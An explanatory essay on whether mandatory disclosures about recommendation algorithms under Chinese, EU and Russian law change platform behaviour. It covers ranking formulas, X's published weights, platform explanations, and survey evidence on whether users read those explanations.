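# Do legally required disclosures about recommendation algorithms change anything?

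## What the three laws require, and how disclosure could change anything

A recommender system is software that selects or orders what a user of an online service sees, such as the posts in a social feed, the next video, or the products at the top of a shop's page. Since 2022, three jurisdictions have made companies explain these systems. China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), a regulation on online intermediaries and platforms, began to apply to the largest services in August 2023, and Russia's Federal Law 408-FZ took effect in October 2023. The three laws overlap a good deal. *The Legal Issue of Deterrence of Algorithmic Control of Digital Platforms* (Kharitonova, Malik and Yang, 2023) compared these jurisdictions and India shortly before the Russian law passed. It found recurring demands that platforms publish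 how their recommendations work, tell users about the processing of their personal data, and let users refuse that processing.

Compliance with such rules is fairly easy to observe, but their effect is harder to see because a company can publish an accurate explanation that nobody opens, or file a thorough description that no official reads. What an explanation could contain depends on how a feed is made.

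### How a feed gets its order

A large service holds far more items than anyone could scroll through, so ranking runs in stages. Software first gathers candidates, perhaps a few hundred or a few thousand out of millions: recent posts from accounts the user follows, videos that people with similar habits watched to the end, items popular in the user's region. A trained model then estimates, for each candidate, how likely this user is to react to it in various ways, such as liking it, commenting on it, finishing it or hiding it. A formula turns those estimates into one score, and the service shows the highest scores first, usually after some late adjustments such as spacing out posts from the same account. A common form of the formula is a weighted sum:

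score = Σₖ (weight of reaction k × predicted probability of reaction k)

The model learns the probabilities from past behaviour. The company chooses the weights and can give a negative weight to a reaction it wants to avoid, such as hiding a post.

In an example with invented figures, a model predicts that a user has a 20% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1% chance of commenting on it. For a quarrelsome political post, the chances are 5% and 4%. If a like counts 1 and a comment counts 3, the photo scores 0.20 + 0.03 = 0.23 and the political post scores 0.05 + 0.12 = 0.17, so the photo comes first. If a comment counts 10 instead, the scores become 0.30 and 0.45, and the political post comes first even though the user, the posts and the predictions are unchanged.

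The same disclosure, "we consider likes and comments, and comments count for more", would be true of both feeds in the example. EU law requires platforms to publish their "main parameters", meaning the criteria that matter most in deciding what to recommend, and the reasons for their relative importance. *Algorithmic transparency under the DSA* (2026), a guide by the law firm Freshfields, interprets this as not requiring platforms to disclose every parameter or the individual weights. On that interpretation, a platform could raise a weight from 3 to 10 without changing its published text. Real systems are also much more complex than the example. Freshfields says they often have millions of factors, and the models change continuously with new data.

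The service uses personal data to estimate the probabilities. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict a person's traits, interests or behaviour, a definition the DSA takes from the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation. Estimating whether a particular user will finish a particular video is therefore profiling. A feed without profiling might instead order items by date or by popularity among all users. Broadly, according to Freshfields, the service may use what users have entered themselves but may not process personal data to learn more about them. A list of posts from followed accounts, newest first, would seem to meet that test. It is still a recommender system, because the DSA's definition covers any automated means of setting the order or prominence of information, so turning profiling off replaces one ranking with another.

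### Who has to do what

China was first to issue rules, on 31 December 2021, and they took effect on 1 March 2022. Four government bodies issued them, with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) coordinating. *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022) is an English translation. The Provisions cover much more than social feeds. They apply to personalised recommendation, ranking, search filtering, the generation of synthetic content, and "dispatching", which includes the software that assigns orders to delivery riders. Services of any size must explain their algorithms and let users opt out. Only services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities" must register their algorithms with the CAC, and the Provisions do not define either term.

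The DSA dates from October 2022, and EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* (2022) reproduces its articles. Any online platform that uses a recommender system must explain it, unless the platform is a small or micro-enterprise, a group the European Commission describes as exempt from some of the more burdensome rules. The DSA places heavier duties on platforms that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated as very large, and on search engines of the same size. According to a Commission press release, these duties applied to a first group of 19 services from the end of August 2023. The remaining platforms came under the DSA on 17 February 2024.

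Russia's law amends the country's general statute on information. President Putin signed it on 31 July 2023 and it came into force on 1 October. According to Pepeliaev Group's *The law has been signed on how to use recommendation engines* (2023), a summary by a Russian law firm, it applies to owners of websites, information systems and software that use data about the preferences of users in Russia to supply information. Only state bodies and operators of state information systems are exempt, so the law covers other owners whatever their size. *Online recommendation services to be regulated in Russia* (Eltovskiy and Kurbanov, 2023) lists video services, e-book shops, social networks and online retailers among those affected. In one respect the law is wider than the DSA, which defines an online platform as a service that stores and spreads information at its users' request. That definition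 excludes a film service that licenses its whole catalogue, but the Russian law covers it.

The table shows which mechanisms each law uses. Article numbers refer to the Chinese Provisions and the DSA. The Russian column follows Pepeliaev Group's account and describes the law as adopted.

| Device | China | European Union | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that a recommender is in use | Yes, "in a clear manner" (Art. 16) | No separate duty; the explanation sits in the terms and conditions | Yes |
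| Published explanation | Basic principles, purposes, main operating mechanisms (Art. 16) | Main parameters, reasons for their relative importance, options to change them (Art. 27) | "Recommendation rules": a free document in Russian on the types and sources of data and the methods of processing |
| Off-switch | Yes: an option that ignores individual characteristics, or a way to turn recommendation off; also control over user tags (Art. 17) | Very large services only: at least one non-profiled option per recommender system (Art. 38) | **None** |
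| Filing with the regulator | Algorithm registry, for services that can sway opinion or mobilise people (Art. 24) | **No algorithm registry**; very large services send in risk and audit reports (Art. 42) | **None** |
| Inspection | Security assessment and inspection by the CAC and other departments (Art. 28) | Very large services: explanations of algorithms on request, on-site inspection (Arts. 40, 69, 72) | Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator, may demand information and access to software and hardware |
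| Risk report and audit | Self-assessment and security assessment (Arts. 24, 27); **no independent audit** | Very large services: yearly risk assessment and independent audit, both published (Arts. 34, 37, 42) | **None** |
| Researcher access | **None** | Very large services: vetted researchers, plus access to publicly visible data (Art. 40) | **None** |
| Sanction | Warning, order to correct, suspension of updates, fine of 10,000–100,000 yuan (Art. 31) | Very large services: fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover (Art. 74) | Order to stop recommending, then blocking; no dedicated fine at adoption |

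The table makes some of the legal requirements look more alike than they are. China's off-switch clause lets providers choose between two designs, and if a user switches recommendation off altogether, the provider must stop the service at once. The DSA requires smaller platforms to provide a selector only if they already offer several ways of ordering the feed, and it does not require them to create one without profiling. The rules on published explanations also differ. A Russian service must say what data it collects and how it processes them, but it has no express duty to rank its criteria by importance. The European text does require that ranking, which is the part of it that comes closest to disclosing the weights in the formula.

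The off-switch cell in the Russian column is empty because the requirement was dropped before the bill reached parliament. *Алгоритмы на службе у государства и корпораций* ("Algorithms in the service of the state and corporations"), an October 2023 newsletter article by pzapiska, reports that Anton Gorelkin, the deputy from the ruling United Russia party who wrote the bill, first wanted platforms to give users a button that turns recommendations off. Yandex and VK, two of the country's largest internet companies, objected. According to the newspaper Kommersant, which pzapiska cites, they feared that users would spend much less time on their sites. The head of an online retailers' association estimated that the industry would lose more than 100 billion roubles a year if recommendations were switched off. Gorelkin brought the bill to parliament in spring 2023 without the button, and Yandex,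 VK and the marketplace Ozon supported it. The industry's estimate was made during lobbying, so it is poor evidence of what a switch would have done, but the episode does show that the companies thought the switch would cost them money and the published explanation would not.

### What the laws are for

The first article of China's Provisions puts "the Socialist core value view", national security and the public interest ahead of the rights of citizens. Later articles apply these priorities to product design by requiring providers to spread "positive energy" and to present material that fits mainstream values on front pages, in pop-up windows and in lists of hot searches. Huld (2021), in *China's Sweeping Recommendation Algorithm Regulations in Effect from March 1*, saw this as a step beyond older internet law, from keeping illegal content off a platform to actively promoting content that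 follows the Party line. The Provisions also give users real rights. Huld thought the requirement to let users view and delete the tags in their own profiles was perhaps the most significant in the text, and the first of its kind anywhere.

The explanatory note to Russia's draft law described the technology in commercial terms, as tools that promote goods and services and hold users' attention, according to Pepeliaev Group. Gorelkin's public case was more political. According to pzapiska, he accused Western social networks in spring 2021 of pushing down Russian content and labelling Russian propagandists and politicians, and Roskomnadzor had already demanded in autumn 2020 that Google lift alleged limits on the YouTube channel of Vladimir Solovyov, a pro-government presenter. The law also bans recommender systems that infringe anyone's rights or Russian legislation. It does not list the infringements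 exhaustively, and Pepeliaev Group expects officials to read the ban broadly. pzapiska nonetheless warned against exaggerating the law's repressive force, since the state could already block foreign services.

The DSA's stated aim is a working internal market with a "safe, predictable and trusted online environment" that protects fundamental rights, including consumer protection. It requires very large platforms to assess the risk that their recommender systems spread illegal material or damage civic discourse, but it does not prescribe which values should guide how they rank lawful content.

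The three laws share no standard for judging whether disclosure has changed anything. If a Chinese news app put more patriotic stories on its home screen after an inspection, the Provisions would have done part of what their drafters intended. A European reader asking whether disclosure gives users more control would count the same result as no gain, or as a loss.

### From disclosure to change

Publishing a description of a feed can change the feed only if someone acts on the description. The provisions in the table suggest this could be users, outside critics, regulators or the companies themselves.

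The user's route is the one officials mention most readily. According to European Commission's *The impact of the Digital Services Act on digital platforms*, the rules should let people discover on what basis platforms rank content and decide whether to opt out. For this to change anything, five things must all be true:

1. The user comes across the explanation.
2. The explanation is accurate, and specific enough to tell the user something new.
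3. The service offers an alternative.
4. The user picks it, and the setting stays as the user left it.
5. The alternative feed differs in some respect that matters, such as time spent, accuracy of information or the user's own satisfaction.

Losses along such a chain multiply. If one user in ten opens the explanation, half of those understand it, and a fifth of those change a setting, the result is one user in a hundred (again with invented figures), and the fifth condition may still not be met. Russian law doesn't provide the third link, unless leaving the service counts as an alternative. A prominent off-switch lets users skip the first two links, because they can use it without reading the explanation. The share of users who use the switch is therefore weak evidence about the explanation's effect.

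Disclosure could work through critics and journalists with far fewer readers. One person who reads the document closely may be enough, provided it contains a claim specific enough to be false. That person then needs a way to test the claim against the feed's behaviour, the freedom to publish the result, and an audience of users, advertisers or legislators whose anger can hurt the company. Finally, the company has to change the feed, not just the wording of the disclosure. Only the DSA gives outsiders a legal right to data for such tests.

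This kind of pressure existed before the disclosure laws did. Kharitonova and colleagues describe two cases from 2021. Researchers showed that YouTube's system was recommending videos that broke YouTube's own rules, and Frances Haugen, a Facebook insider, described in detail how the social network's recommendations worked. Neither case relied on text that a company was legally required to publish. Crediting mandatory disclosure with a similar result would require showing that the mandated text added something that leaks and outside experiments had not already supplied.

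Regulators can demand information that the public never sees. Under the DSA, the Commission can require a very large platform to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its recommender system, and can fine it for incorrect or misleading answers to formal requests. The CAC receives a self-assessment with each registration. Roskomnadzor can ask for access to the software itself once it has identified a breach. To be useful, the information must be true and current, and the regulator must employ people who can understand it. Freshfields points out that technical documentation for machine-learning systems is often hard to understand on its own, and a description written in spring may no longer match the model in use by autumn.

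Even a regulator who fully understands a feed can force a change only if the feed breaks a rule. If no law forbids giving comments a weight of 10, the regulator can't act on learning that number. If the feed does break a rule, the regulator must order a change, the company must comply, and someone must check that the new feed is different. Any success therefore depends on both disclosure, which comes early in this sequence, and coercion, which comes late.

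Companies may also drop a feature before outsiders read the disclosure, because an engineer or lawyer drafting the explanation sees that it would look bad in print. The DSA makes this more plausible than the other two laws do, since it requires very large platforms to assess risks before launching functions likely to have a critical impact on those risks, and to have a compliance department that is independent of operations and has access to top management. China lets companies register up to ten working days after a service starts, although the separate duty to review algorithms regularly could lead them to reconsider a feature sooner.

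The conditions are still strict. The draft has to reach someone with the power to change the product. The required description has to be so specific that the company cannot hide the feature behind vague language, and publishing it has to hurt the company more than removing the feature would. A description as general as "comments count for more than likes" would rarely meet these conditions. This route also leaves the least evidence. If it works, the published document describes a harmless feed, and outsiders cannot tell whether the feed was always harmless without internal records or measurements from before and after the document was drafted.

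### The problem of attribution

If a feed changed after one of these laws took effect, disclosure would be only one possible cause, because each law also includes bans and design duties, which often take effect on the same date as the disclosure rules.

China's Provisions forbid fake likes, the manipulation of search rankings, unreasonable price differences based on a shopper's habits, and algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. They also require delivery platforms to protect riders' pay and rest. If an app stopped charging loyal customers more in the spring of 2022, the ban on such price differences is a more likely cause than the published description of the pricing algorithm. An earlier law might also be the cause. Huld notes that the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, already prohibited price discrimination by automated means, and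 that much else in the Provisions repeats older law.

In the EU, platforms may not use profiling to target advertisements at minors, or target anyone using profiling based on sensitive data such as political views. Their interfaces may not deceive or manipulate users. Very large platforms must also take effective measures against the risks they identify, and the DSA lists adapting their recommender systems as one option. The European Commission's list of improvements since August 2023 includes options to disable the personalised feed on TikTok, Facebook and Instagram, which a design duty requires, and default privacy for younger teenagers' accounts on TikTok and YouTube, which falls under the duty to protect minors. Neither change came from someone reading an explanation of an algorithm. The Commission was describing platforms' first steps, and promised in the same text to check whether they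 were "genuine".

The off-switch is the most awkward case to classify. It is usually listed under transparency, and the published explanation has to mention it. But the law requires the switch itself, which changes the product whether or not any user learns how the ranking works. Any effect of the switch should therefore not be counted as an effect of disclosure.

The gaps in the table help to separate these causes. A European platform with 40 million users has to explain its ranking but need not offer a non-profiled feed, while one with 50 million, once designated, has to do both. Russian services have to explain their ranking but need not offer such a feed. In principle, researchers could compare these services, or compare the same global platform inside and outside the EU before and after August 2023. The comparisons are rough because designation brings risk assessments, audits and the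 threat of large fines at the same time as the feed requirement, and the Russian duty to explain arrived together with a new power to block. Global companies also carry features from one market to another, which shrinks any difference between places even where the law had an effect.

Documents can sometimes show the effect of disclosure better than statistics can. A regulator's decision may name the information it relied on and the change it ordered. If the regulator would have learned the same thing anyway, from complaints or the press, the disclosure rule contributed little and the change came mainly from the power to give orders. If the case rested on an internal test that the company had to hand over, that information was necessary for the change, though not sufficient.

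If a study compares users who saw a notice with users who did not and finds no difference, that is evidence that the notice does little, within the limits of the study's sample. Without such a study, the effect is unknown and may be large or nil. Such studies will probably be missing in China and Russia, where these laws give outside researchers no right to a platform's data.

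## What platforms publish about their ranking, and how much it tells a reader

Users and critics who want to act on a disclosure have to start from text the company itself wrote. As worded, none of the three laws requires that text to include a number, and only the DSA requires a company to tell readers that some inputs count for more than others. Article 27 of the DSA also requires the explanation to be in "plain and intelligible language" and any control for choosing among feeds to be easy to reach from the recommendations.

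### Five explanations side by side

| Service | Where the explanation is | What it covers | What the user can adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | "System cards", linked from the terms and conditions | Signals behind each kind of recommendation, such as Reels, Stories and Explore | Words to filter out, reasons for disliking a post, a non-profiled feed |
| TikTok | Help Centre, linked from the terms and conditions | Parameters that decide what appears and in what order | Words and hashtags to filter out, a non-profiled feed |
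| Yandex Music (Russia) | Recommendation rules | Types of data, general methods, the metric that the ranking maximises | Likes and dislikes, favourite genres and artists, mood and familiarity settings |
| Cyberprotect (Russia) | Recommendation rules | Four general methods, five types of data, three sources | Nothing |
| Douyin (China) | Interest tags inside the app | Topics that the app thinks the user likes | Each tag, and how much it counts |

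The rows on Instagram, TikTok and Douyin draw on *Navigating the Digital Services Act*, a short workshop paper by Reviglio and Fabbri (2024). They chose Instagram and TikTok as emblematic cases, so their findings apply only to those two platforms in 2024. They thought Instagram's cards were detailed enough for users to understand how their own behaviour could change what they see. But neither platform let users alter the parameters it described. For example, users could block a hashtag but could not make Instagram give comments less weight. Reviglio and Fabbri also doubted that a link from the terms and conditions satisfies a law that requires the explanation in the terms themselves, and they warned of "transparency washing".

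A local broadcaster, the Nizhnekamsk Television and Radio Company, has posted a copy of Yandex's rules as its own rules for Yandex widgets. Yandex goes further than the law requires by stating that Yandex Music orders tracks to maximise a quality metric, which rewards listening time within the day and the number of days per week on which the user listens. This tells the reader what the ranking is for, which a list of signals would not. Yandex adds that it tunes this metric to follow a better but more resource-intensive measure of how interesting users find the music. It doesn't disclose how closely the two measures agree or give any weights.

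Much of the rest is boilerplate. Yandex repeats the paragraph about the metric almost word for word for the film service Kinopoisk and the e-book service Bookmate, replacing listening with watching or reading. The narrow statements are more useful. For its event listings, Yandex writes that choosing a city is the only thing a user can do there that affects which concerts are recommended, because the recommendations come from the user's history on Yandex Music. A tester could check that claim by giving two accounts the same listening history, clicking on different concerts in each, and comparing the results. Yandex also discloses that it chooses which subscription offer to show based partly on the user's location, device and estimated likelihood of accepting a trial, which many customers would probably not have guessed.

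The broadcaster copied all this, including Yandex's "we" and support address. Visitors who wonder why a widget on the broadcaster's site shows them a particular item have to read past entries on music, films, e-books and concerts. The broadcaster could hardly have written anything better, because the law requires the site's owner to publish the explanation, but it is the widget's supplier who knows how the widget works.

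Cyberprotect, a Moscow software company, wrote its own text, which is less informative. Its recommendation rules, which its general director approved on 1 September 2025, begin by restating the legal requirements. They then list four methods: recommending items similar to those a user liked, recommending what similar users liked, applying knowledge of the subject area, and combining several methods. Those cover almost every way to make recommendations. The data types are just as broad, and the sources include "open databases" that the company does not name. One clause provides that a justified departure from the rules is not in itself unethical or unfair. Another allows the company to change the text without notifying users. It would be very hard to show that any statement in the document is false, and it appears to comply with the Russian law.

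Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, shows users the tags it has assigned to them. Reviglio and Fabbri describe tags such as "food delicacies", which divides into "scouting restaurants", "traditional snacks" and others, and users can set how strongly each one counts. Users can learn from the tags what Douyin has concluded about them, but little about how it ranks videos. Article 17 requires this feature as part of users' right to control their tags, separately from the general explanation required under Article 16.

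### What a list of parameters leaves out

None of these texts would let a reader work out which of two posts ranks higher. X, formerly Twitter, has published weights that make at least a simplified version of this calculation possible. In the 2023 weights, a reply counted 13.5 and a like 0.5. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) notes that the weights X published in August 2026 cut the reply to 5 and left the like at 0.5.

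The following example uses X's weights but invented probabilities. A user has a 30% chance of liking a picture of a neighbour's puppy and a 1% chance of replying to it. The same user has a 4% chance of liking a post that insults fans of their football club and a 3% chance of replying to it.

| Post | Score with 2023 weights | Score with August 2026 weights |
|---|---|---|
| Puppy | 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 13.5 = **0.285** | 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 5 = **0.200** |
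| Insult | 0.04 × 0.5 + 0.03 × 13.5 = **0.425** | 0.04 × 0.5 + 0.03 × 5 = **0.170** |

The insult ranks first under the 2023 weights, but the puppy ranks first under the August 2026 weights. A reply counted 27 times as much as a like in 2023 and ten times as much in August 2026, so a disclosure saying only that replies count more than likes would have been true both times.

After scoring posts, X multiplies the scores of those from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like") (Antipov, 2026). If the puppy post comes from an account the user does not follow and the insult comes from one they do, the puppy post's score drops to 0.150 and the insult ranks first again.

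Readers can misinterpret even exact weights. In the August release, a user's report of a post had a weight of −234, and people soon began to claim that one report cancels out 468 likes. X's developers added a correction the next day. The weights multiply the predicted chance that a particular viewer will react, not the number of reactions, and on average a like is more than a thousand times as likely as a report. Reports therefore move the average score less than half as much as likes do (468 ÷ 1,000). This makes the DSA's phrase "relative importance" ambiguous, because a company could justify listing reports first, since their weight is the largest, or below likes, since reports rarely affect the order.

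In March 2025 the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre in Washington, proposed a fuller standard in its report *Better Feeds*. Platforms would publish the sources of their input data, the weights, the metrics they use to measure long-term value to users, and the metrics they use to judge the teams that build the recommender. The standard would have exposed the cut in X's reply weight, and it would require every platform to make the kind of statement about its aims that Yandex made. To prevent the mistake about the 468 likes, platforms would also have to publish how often each reaction typically occurs.

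### What outsiders learned from X's code

X's releases show how much a reader gains when a company publishes far more than any of the three laws requires. Because X published them voluntarily, they aren't evidence of what a legal duty achieves.

Twitter first published its ranking code on 31 March 2023. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, examined it in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* (2023). He thought the weights were the most important part of the release, but they were not in the code because Twitter adjusted them often and stored them separately. He could tell from the formula that Twitter apparently did not raise a post's score when a user only lingered over it, and that negative feedback carried a high weight, so users could improve their feeds by marking posts they did not want. He could not tell why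 a given post reached a given person, since Twitter had withheld the trained models and the data on privacy grounds. The code also showed that Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers by two to four, but the effect was hard to interpret because doubling a score does not double a post's reach.

Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, examined the version that X released in 2025, about 615,000 lines of code. They began with the finished timeline and traced each decision back to the components that produced it. At each step they checked that the live system could actually reach the code in question. They then sorted the components into four classes:

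1. The logic and its values are both visible.
2. The logic is visible, but X sets the values elsewhere.
3. Only a call to an outside service or closed model is visible.
4. Only a name is visible.

The components that filter and rank posts fell into the last two classes. Bekavac and Mayer counted 13 points at which live code depended on a model, service, list or setting that X had not released. They also found 36 references to parameters in leftover 2023 code, which could be mistaken for further gaps, but the 2025 system no longer reached that code. The problem grew when X began using Grok, its large language model, to label and rank posts, because the release contained neither Grok's instructions nor its weights.

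X opened a new code repository in January 2026, and according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), its owner, Elon Musk, promised an update every four weeks. The ranking weights appeared to be missing. In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026), the social scientist Gregor Wiedemann argued that the new version was less transparent than it looked, because a trained model now made choices that programmers had once written out as rules. Someone reading the code can find a line that favours one account, but not a preference that the model learned from users' past reactions.

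The release of 13 August 2026 was much fuller. Antipov lists the working weights, the visibility filters, the spam scoring, and the code that X uses to train and run its ranking model. Bekavac and Mayer's count of 13 gaps does not apply to this version, and X has closed at least one gap of the kind they found. In the 2025 code, the discount on posts from unfollowed accounts had a default of 0.75, which X could override without readers seeing the change. The August configuration gives the value as 0.75. The release also included a long list of labels that limit a post's reach, including one reserved for emergencies that keeps a post out of the home feed. X began testing a tool that lets some users download a summary of the labels on their own account and posts, which the published code cannot show.

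Readers still have to trust that X runs the code it publishes. In July 2026 Musk promised to invite outside reviewers to check this, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) ("Musk: X goes fully open source"). The public code also doesn't always show whether a rule is in use. Peter Mick, who reads each release closely and writes advice for people who post on X, described a new rule in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* (2026). If X has labelled a post as fishing for replies, the rule takes away the post's credit for predicted replies. The final switch for the rule was not in the public code, so Mick could only guess that it was on.

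Published weights can explain an effect that researchers have measured from outside the platform. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied 715 American users of X, who installed a browser extension that recorded their feeds in September and October 2024. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that the algorithm tended to amplify posts that clashed with the values users said they held. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions but seemed to have an outsized influence, and people often replied to posts they disagreed with. The study was observational, so it could not isolate the cause, but an obvious candidate is the published formula, in which a reply counts 27 times as much as a like.

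X later changed how it treats replies. Nikita Bier, its former head of product, told critics in August 2026 that the company had known people who replied angrily were being shown more of the same. Bier wrote that a month earlier X had greatly increased the credit for predicted replies to friends' posts, and that "ragebait" had fallen by an order of magnitude, but gave no data. If Bier is right, weights matter a great deal, but this is poor evidence that publishing them matters. X made the change before the August release, and Bier attributed it to what the company already knew. The old reply weight had been public since 2023, so outside criticism may have contributed, but nothing in Bier's account suggests it did.

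### Trade secrets, gaming and ageing

Companies give three main reasons for not publishing more. Competitors could copy their work, people could use the details to manipulate the feed, and the information could go out of date almost at once.

The first reason is weak when applied to weights. Narayanan points out that recommenders built to maximise engagement follow a well-known template, so their code reveals little new. The trained models and the data on users' behaviour are harder to replace, and a list of weights contains neither. A rival that copied X's weight of 5 for a reply would gain little without a model that makes similar predictions. One company's willingness to publish makes a blanket claim of secrecy harder to defend, though it does not prove that publishing is harmless for every company. In *A Menu of Recommender Transparency Options*, published by Tech Policy Press, Bengani,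 Stray and Thorburn accept that some disclosures could expose trade secrets or weaken security. But they think much of the resistance is about avoiding embarrassment, and they cite Meta executives who worried about "giving away too much".

The worry about gaming is more serious, though it applies to some disclosures more than others. Meta explained in *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023) that it gives only examples of the signals it uses to push down low-quality content, because disclosing some signals would help people get around its defences. That is a good reason not to disclose how a spam filter recognises spam, but a much weaker reason to hide how much a like counts in ranking, since people who post for a living already assume that reactions help them.

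People have tried to use X's published ranking details to their advantage, and X has responded. Mick turns each release into a list of things to do and avoid, and in November 2026 X added labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. Some rules still work when everyone knows them. For example, X counts a report or a block in its ranking only if the post reached that person in the home feed, so a group that opens a post from a shared link and reports it together should have little effect. Whether manipulation rose after the August release is unknown. Measuring it would require counts of such posts from before and after the release, and people were pushing others to reply long before X published any weights.

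One compromise is to give the sensitive details only to people who must protect them. Panoptykon and People vs Big Tech's *Fixing Recommender Systems* proposes that regulators, independent researchers and auditors receive the input features, training data, performance records and the exact objective each model is trained to meet. This answers most of the concern about secrecy and gaming, but journalists and ordinary users would still have only the public text.

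The weights change quickly. Mick recorded five values for "not interested" between August and early December 2026: −43.2, −47.52, −52.272, −53.07 and −55.72. He concluded that the penalty had grown. But X had also raised the weight of a like from 0.5 to 0.708, so the penalty had shrunk relative to likes, with one "not interested" outweighing about 86 likes in August and about 79 in December. A reader who had only the August figures, or who followed only one weight, would have got this wrong.

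That is a reason to date each version and keep the old ones, as X's public repository does, rather than publish less. A vague sentence stays accurate longer only because it commits the company to so little. Cyberprotect's rules could stay accurate for years, and if the company changed them, users would have to notice for themselves.

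## Whether users read explanations and act on them

No published study appears to have compared users' behaviour before and after a notice required by one of the three laws went up. The available evidence covers separate steps between a notice and a change in behaviour, and much of it comes from imitation shopping sites rather than social feeds. It suggests that most users never reach the general explanation, and that people who learn how a ranking works are more likely to change their opinion of it than their choices.

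### Reaching the explanation

The DSA requires platforms to put the explanation in their terms and conditions, where few users are likely to read it. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. Nobody seems to have published the same figure for the ranking section of a social network's terms.

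In *Behind the Feed*, Guo and Wei (2026) examined the mobile apps of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, X and LinkedIn and recorded 210 places where the interface explained an algorithmic decision or let the user respond to one. Of these, 114 concerned recommendations, and only 10 of the 114 (9%) were visible beside the recommended item, compared with 36% for advertising. Across all 210, the median number of taps needed was two for a menu or information panel, four for a settings page and five for a documentation page. Guo and Wei counted features of the apps and did not observe users. They also warn that the counts are a snapshot, because interfaces differ by region and change with each company's tests.

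Moving the disclosure onto the same page as the ranking would help less than one might expect. EU law required online marketplaces to disclose their ranking criteria even before the DSA, and the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Clear and intuitive disclosures benefit consumers on online marketplaces* (2022) reports an experiment on how to present these disclosures. In 2020, just over 1,000 Danes chose hotels on mock-ups of four booking sites. Each site listed 12 hotels, six of which had paid for a better position, and included a general statement on the page that payments affected the order.

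Afterwards, 32% to 38% of participants said they had noticed a statement about the search results. Of those, 22% to 34% could pick out what it had been about, so only 7% to 13% of all participants had both noticed and understood it. A coloured background and clearer wording raised that share somewhat, but it stayed low.

Labels on the hotels themselves did much better. With the small labels then in use, 25% of participants knew they had seen paid results. With large, plainly worded labels next to the hotel's name, 65% knew in one redesigned version and 71% in the other. The redesigned versions also marked six hotels instead of three, which could account for part of the gain. But in one of them, the three extra hotels had only an icon, which the general statement explained, and very few people connected the icon with payment. The Authority therefore thought the extra markings probably did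 not cause the gain in that version.

The explanation the DSA requires is more like the general statement than the label, and users have to go further to find it. It is also harder to turn into a label, because "paid ranking" is a single fact about one hotel, whereas a post's position in a feed depends on hundreds of signals and on all the other posts that could have taken its place.

### What people know, and whether they want to know more

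People who don't realise that software orders their feed have no reason to look for an explanation of it. *Contesting personalized recommender systems* (2024) cites work from 2015 and 2021 which found that fewer than half of users in Germany, the UK and the US knew that recommender systems curate their social media feeds. In the Max-Planck-Institut für Bildungsforschung's German survey, *Künstliche Intelligenz in Online-Umgebungen* ("Artificial intelligence in online environments"), most people knew that AI is used online for tasks such as ranking search results (59%) and advertising on social media (57%). Only 34% were familiar with the concept of recommendation services, though this figure doesn't measure how many knew whether AI orders a particular feed.

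A more recent Czech survey had similar results. *Algorithmic personalization* (Moravec, Hynek and colleagues, 2025) used answers from 1,213 people to score how well different social groups understand personalised content. Most internet users believe that everyone sees the same content online, according to a magazine's account of the research, Reporterzy.info's *Algorithmic personalization study. Who and how understands digital media* (2025). These surveys asked about personalisation in general, so even a sharp rise in awareness after 2023 would not show that anyone had read a DSA explanation.

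The main Russian survey measured how often internet users looked at recommendations, not whether they read explanations of them or acted on those explanations. Researchers at the Higher School of Economics in Moscow questioned 10,021 people aged 14 and over between 4 August and 7 September 2022, a year before the recommendation law passed. Kuzina and Shcherbakov (2023), in *Алгоритмы рекомендуют, люди решают* ("Algorithms recommend, people decide"), report that 60% of internet users looked at recommendations in at least one of ten categories "often" or "almost always". News was the most common category at 40%, followed by films and series at 32% and music at 29%.

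Kuzina and Shcherbakov also found that 61% of people who regularly looked at recommended products had bought something online for less than in the nearest shop, compared with 43% of those who rarely looked and 26% of those who said they received no such recommendations. Keen online shoppers probably look at more recommendations and also find more low prices, so this is weak evidence that the recommendations saved anyone money. The figures do show that many Russians had reason to like recommendations before the law required a notice about them. The survey did not cover whether people knew how services chose the items, so it can't serve as a baseline for the notice's effect on awareness.

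Later Russian polling doesn't fill the gap. In a telephone survey of 1,600 adults by the pollster VCIOM on 8 August 2025, reported by the state news agency TASS, respondents were worried about AI that evaluates people by their behaviour and emotions. VCIOM gave recommendation algorithms as an example in its own commentary, but the reported results don't cover notices. No comparable figures on Chinese users' awareness of the notices seem to be public. A 2021 commentary in The Diplomat, written while the Chinese rules were still a draft, predicted that the "overwhelming majority" of users would ignore the new controls because they liked the recommendations or didn't want the bother, but the prediction didn't cover explanations.

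How much people care depends heavily on what they are asked. BVDW (2025), the trade association of Germany's digital industry, had Kantar Media survey 1,000 internet users aged 16 and over in the summer of 2025. More than half expected transparency about the use of their data, but 67% found personalisation appropriate and one in five found it inappropriate. The association's members profit from personalisation, so its framing of the results calls for some caution. *Contesting personalized recommender systems* asked 6,217 people in six countries about their intentions, and about 20% said they would opt out of personalised recommendations. Germans, the only EU respondents, were particularly inclined to opt out.

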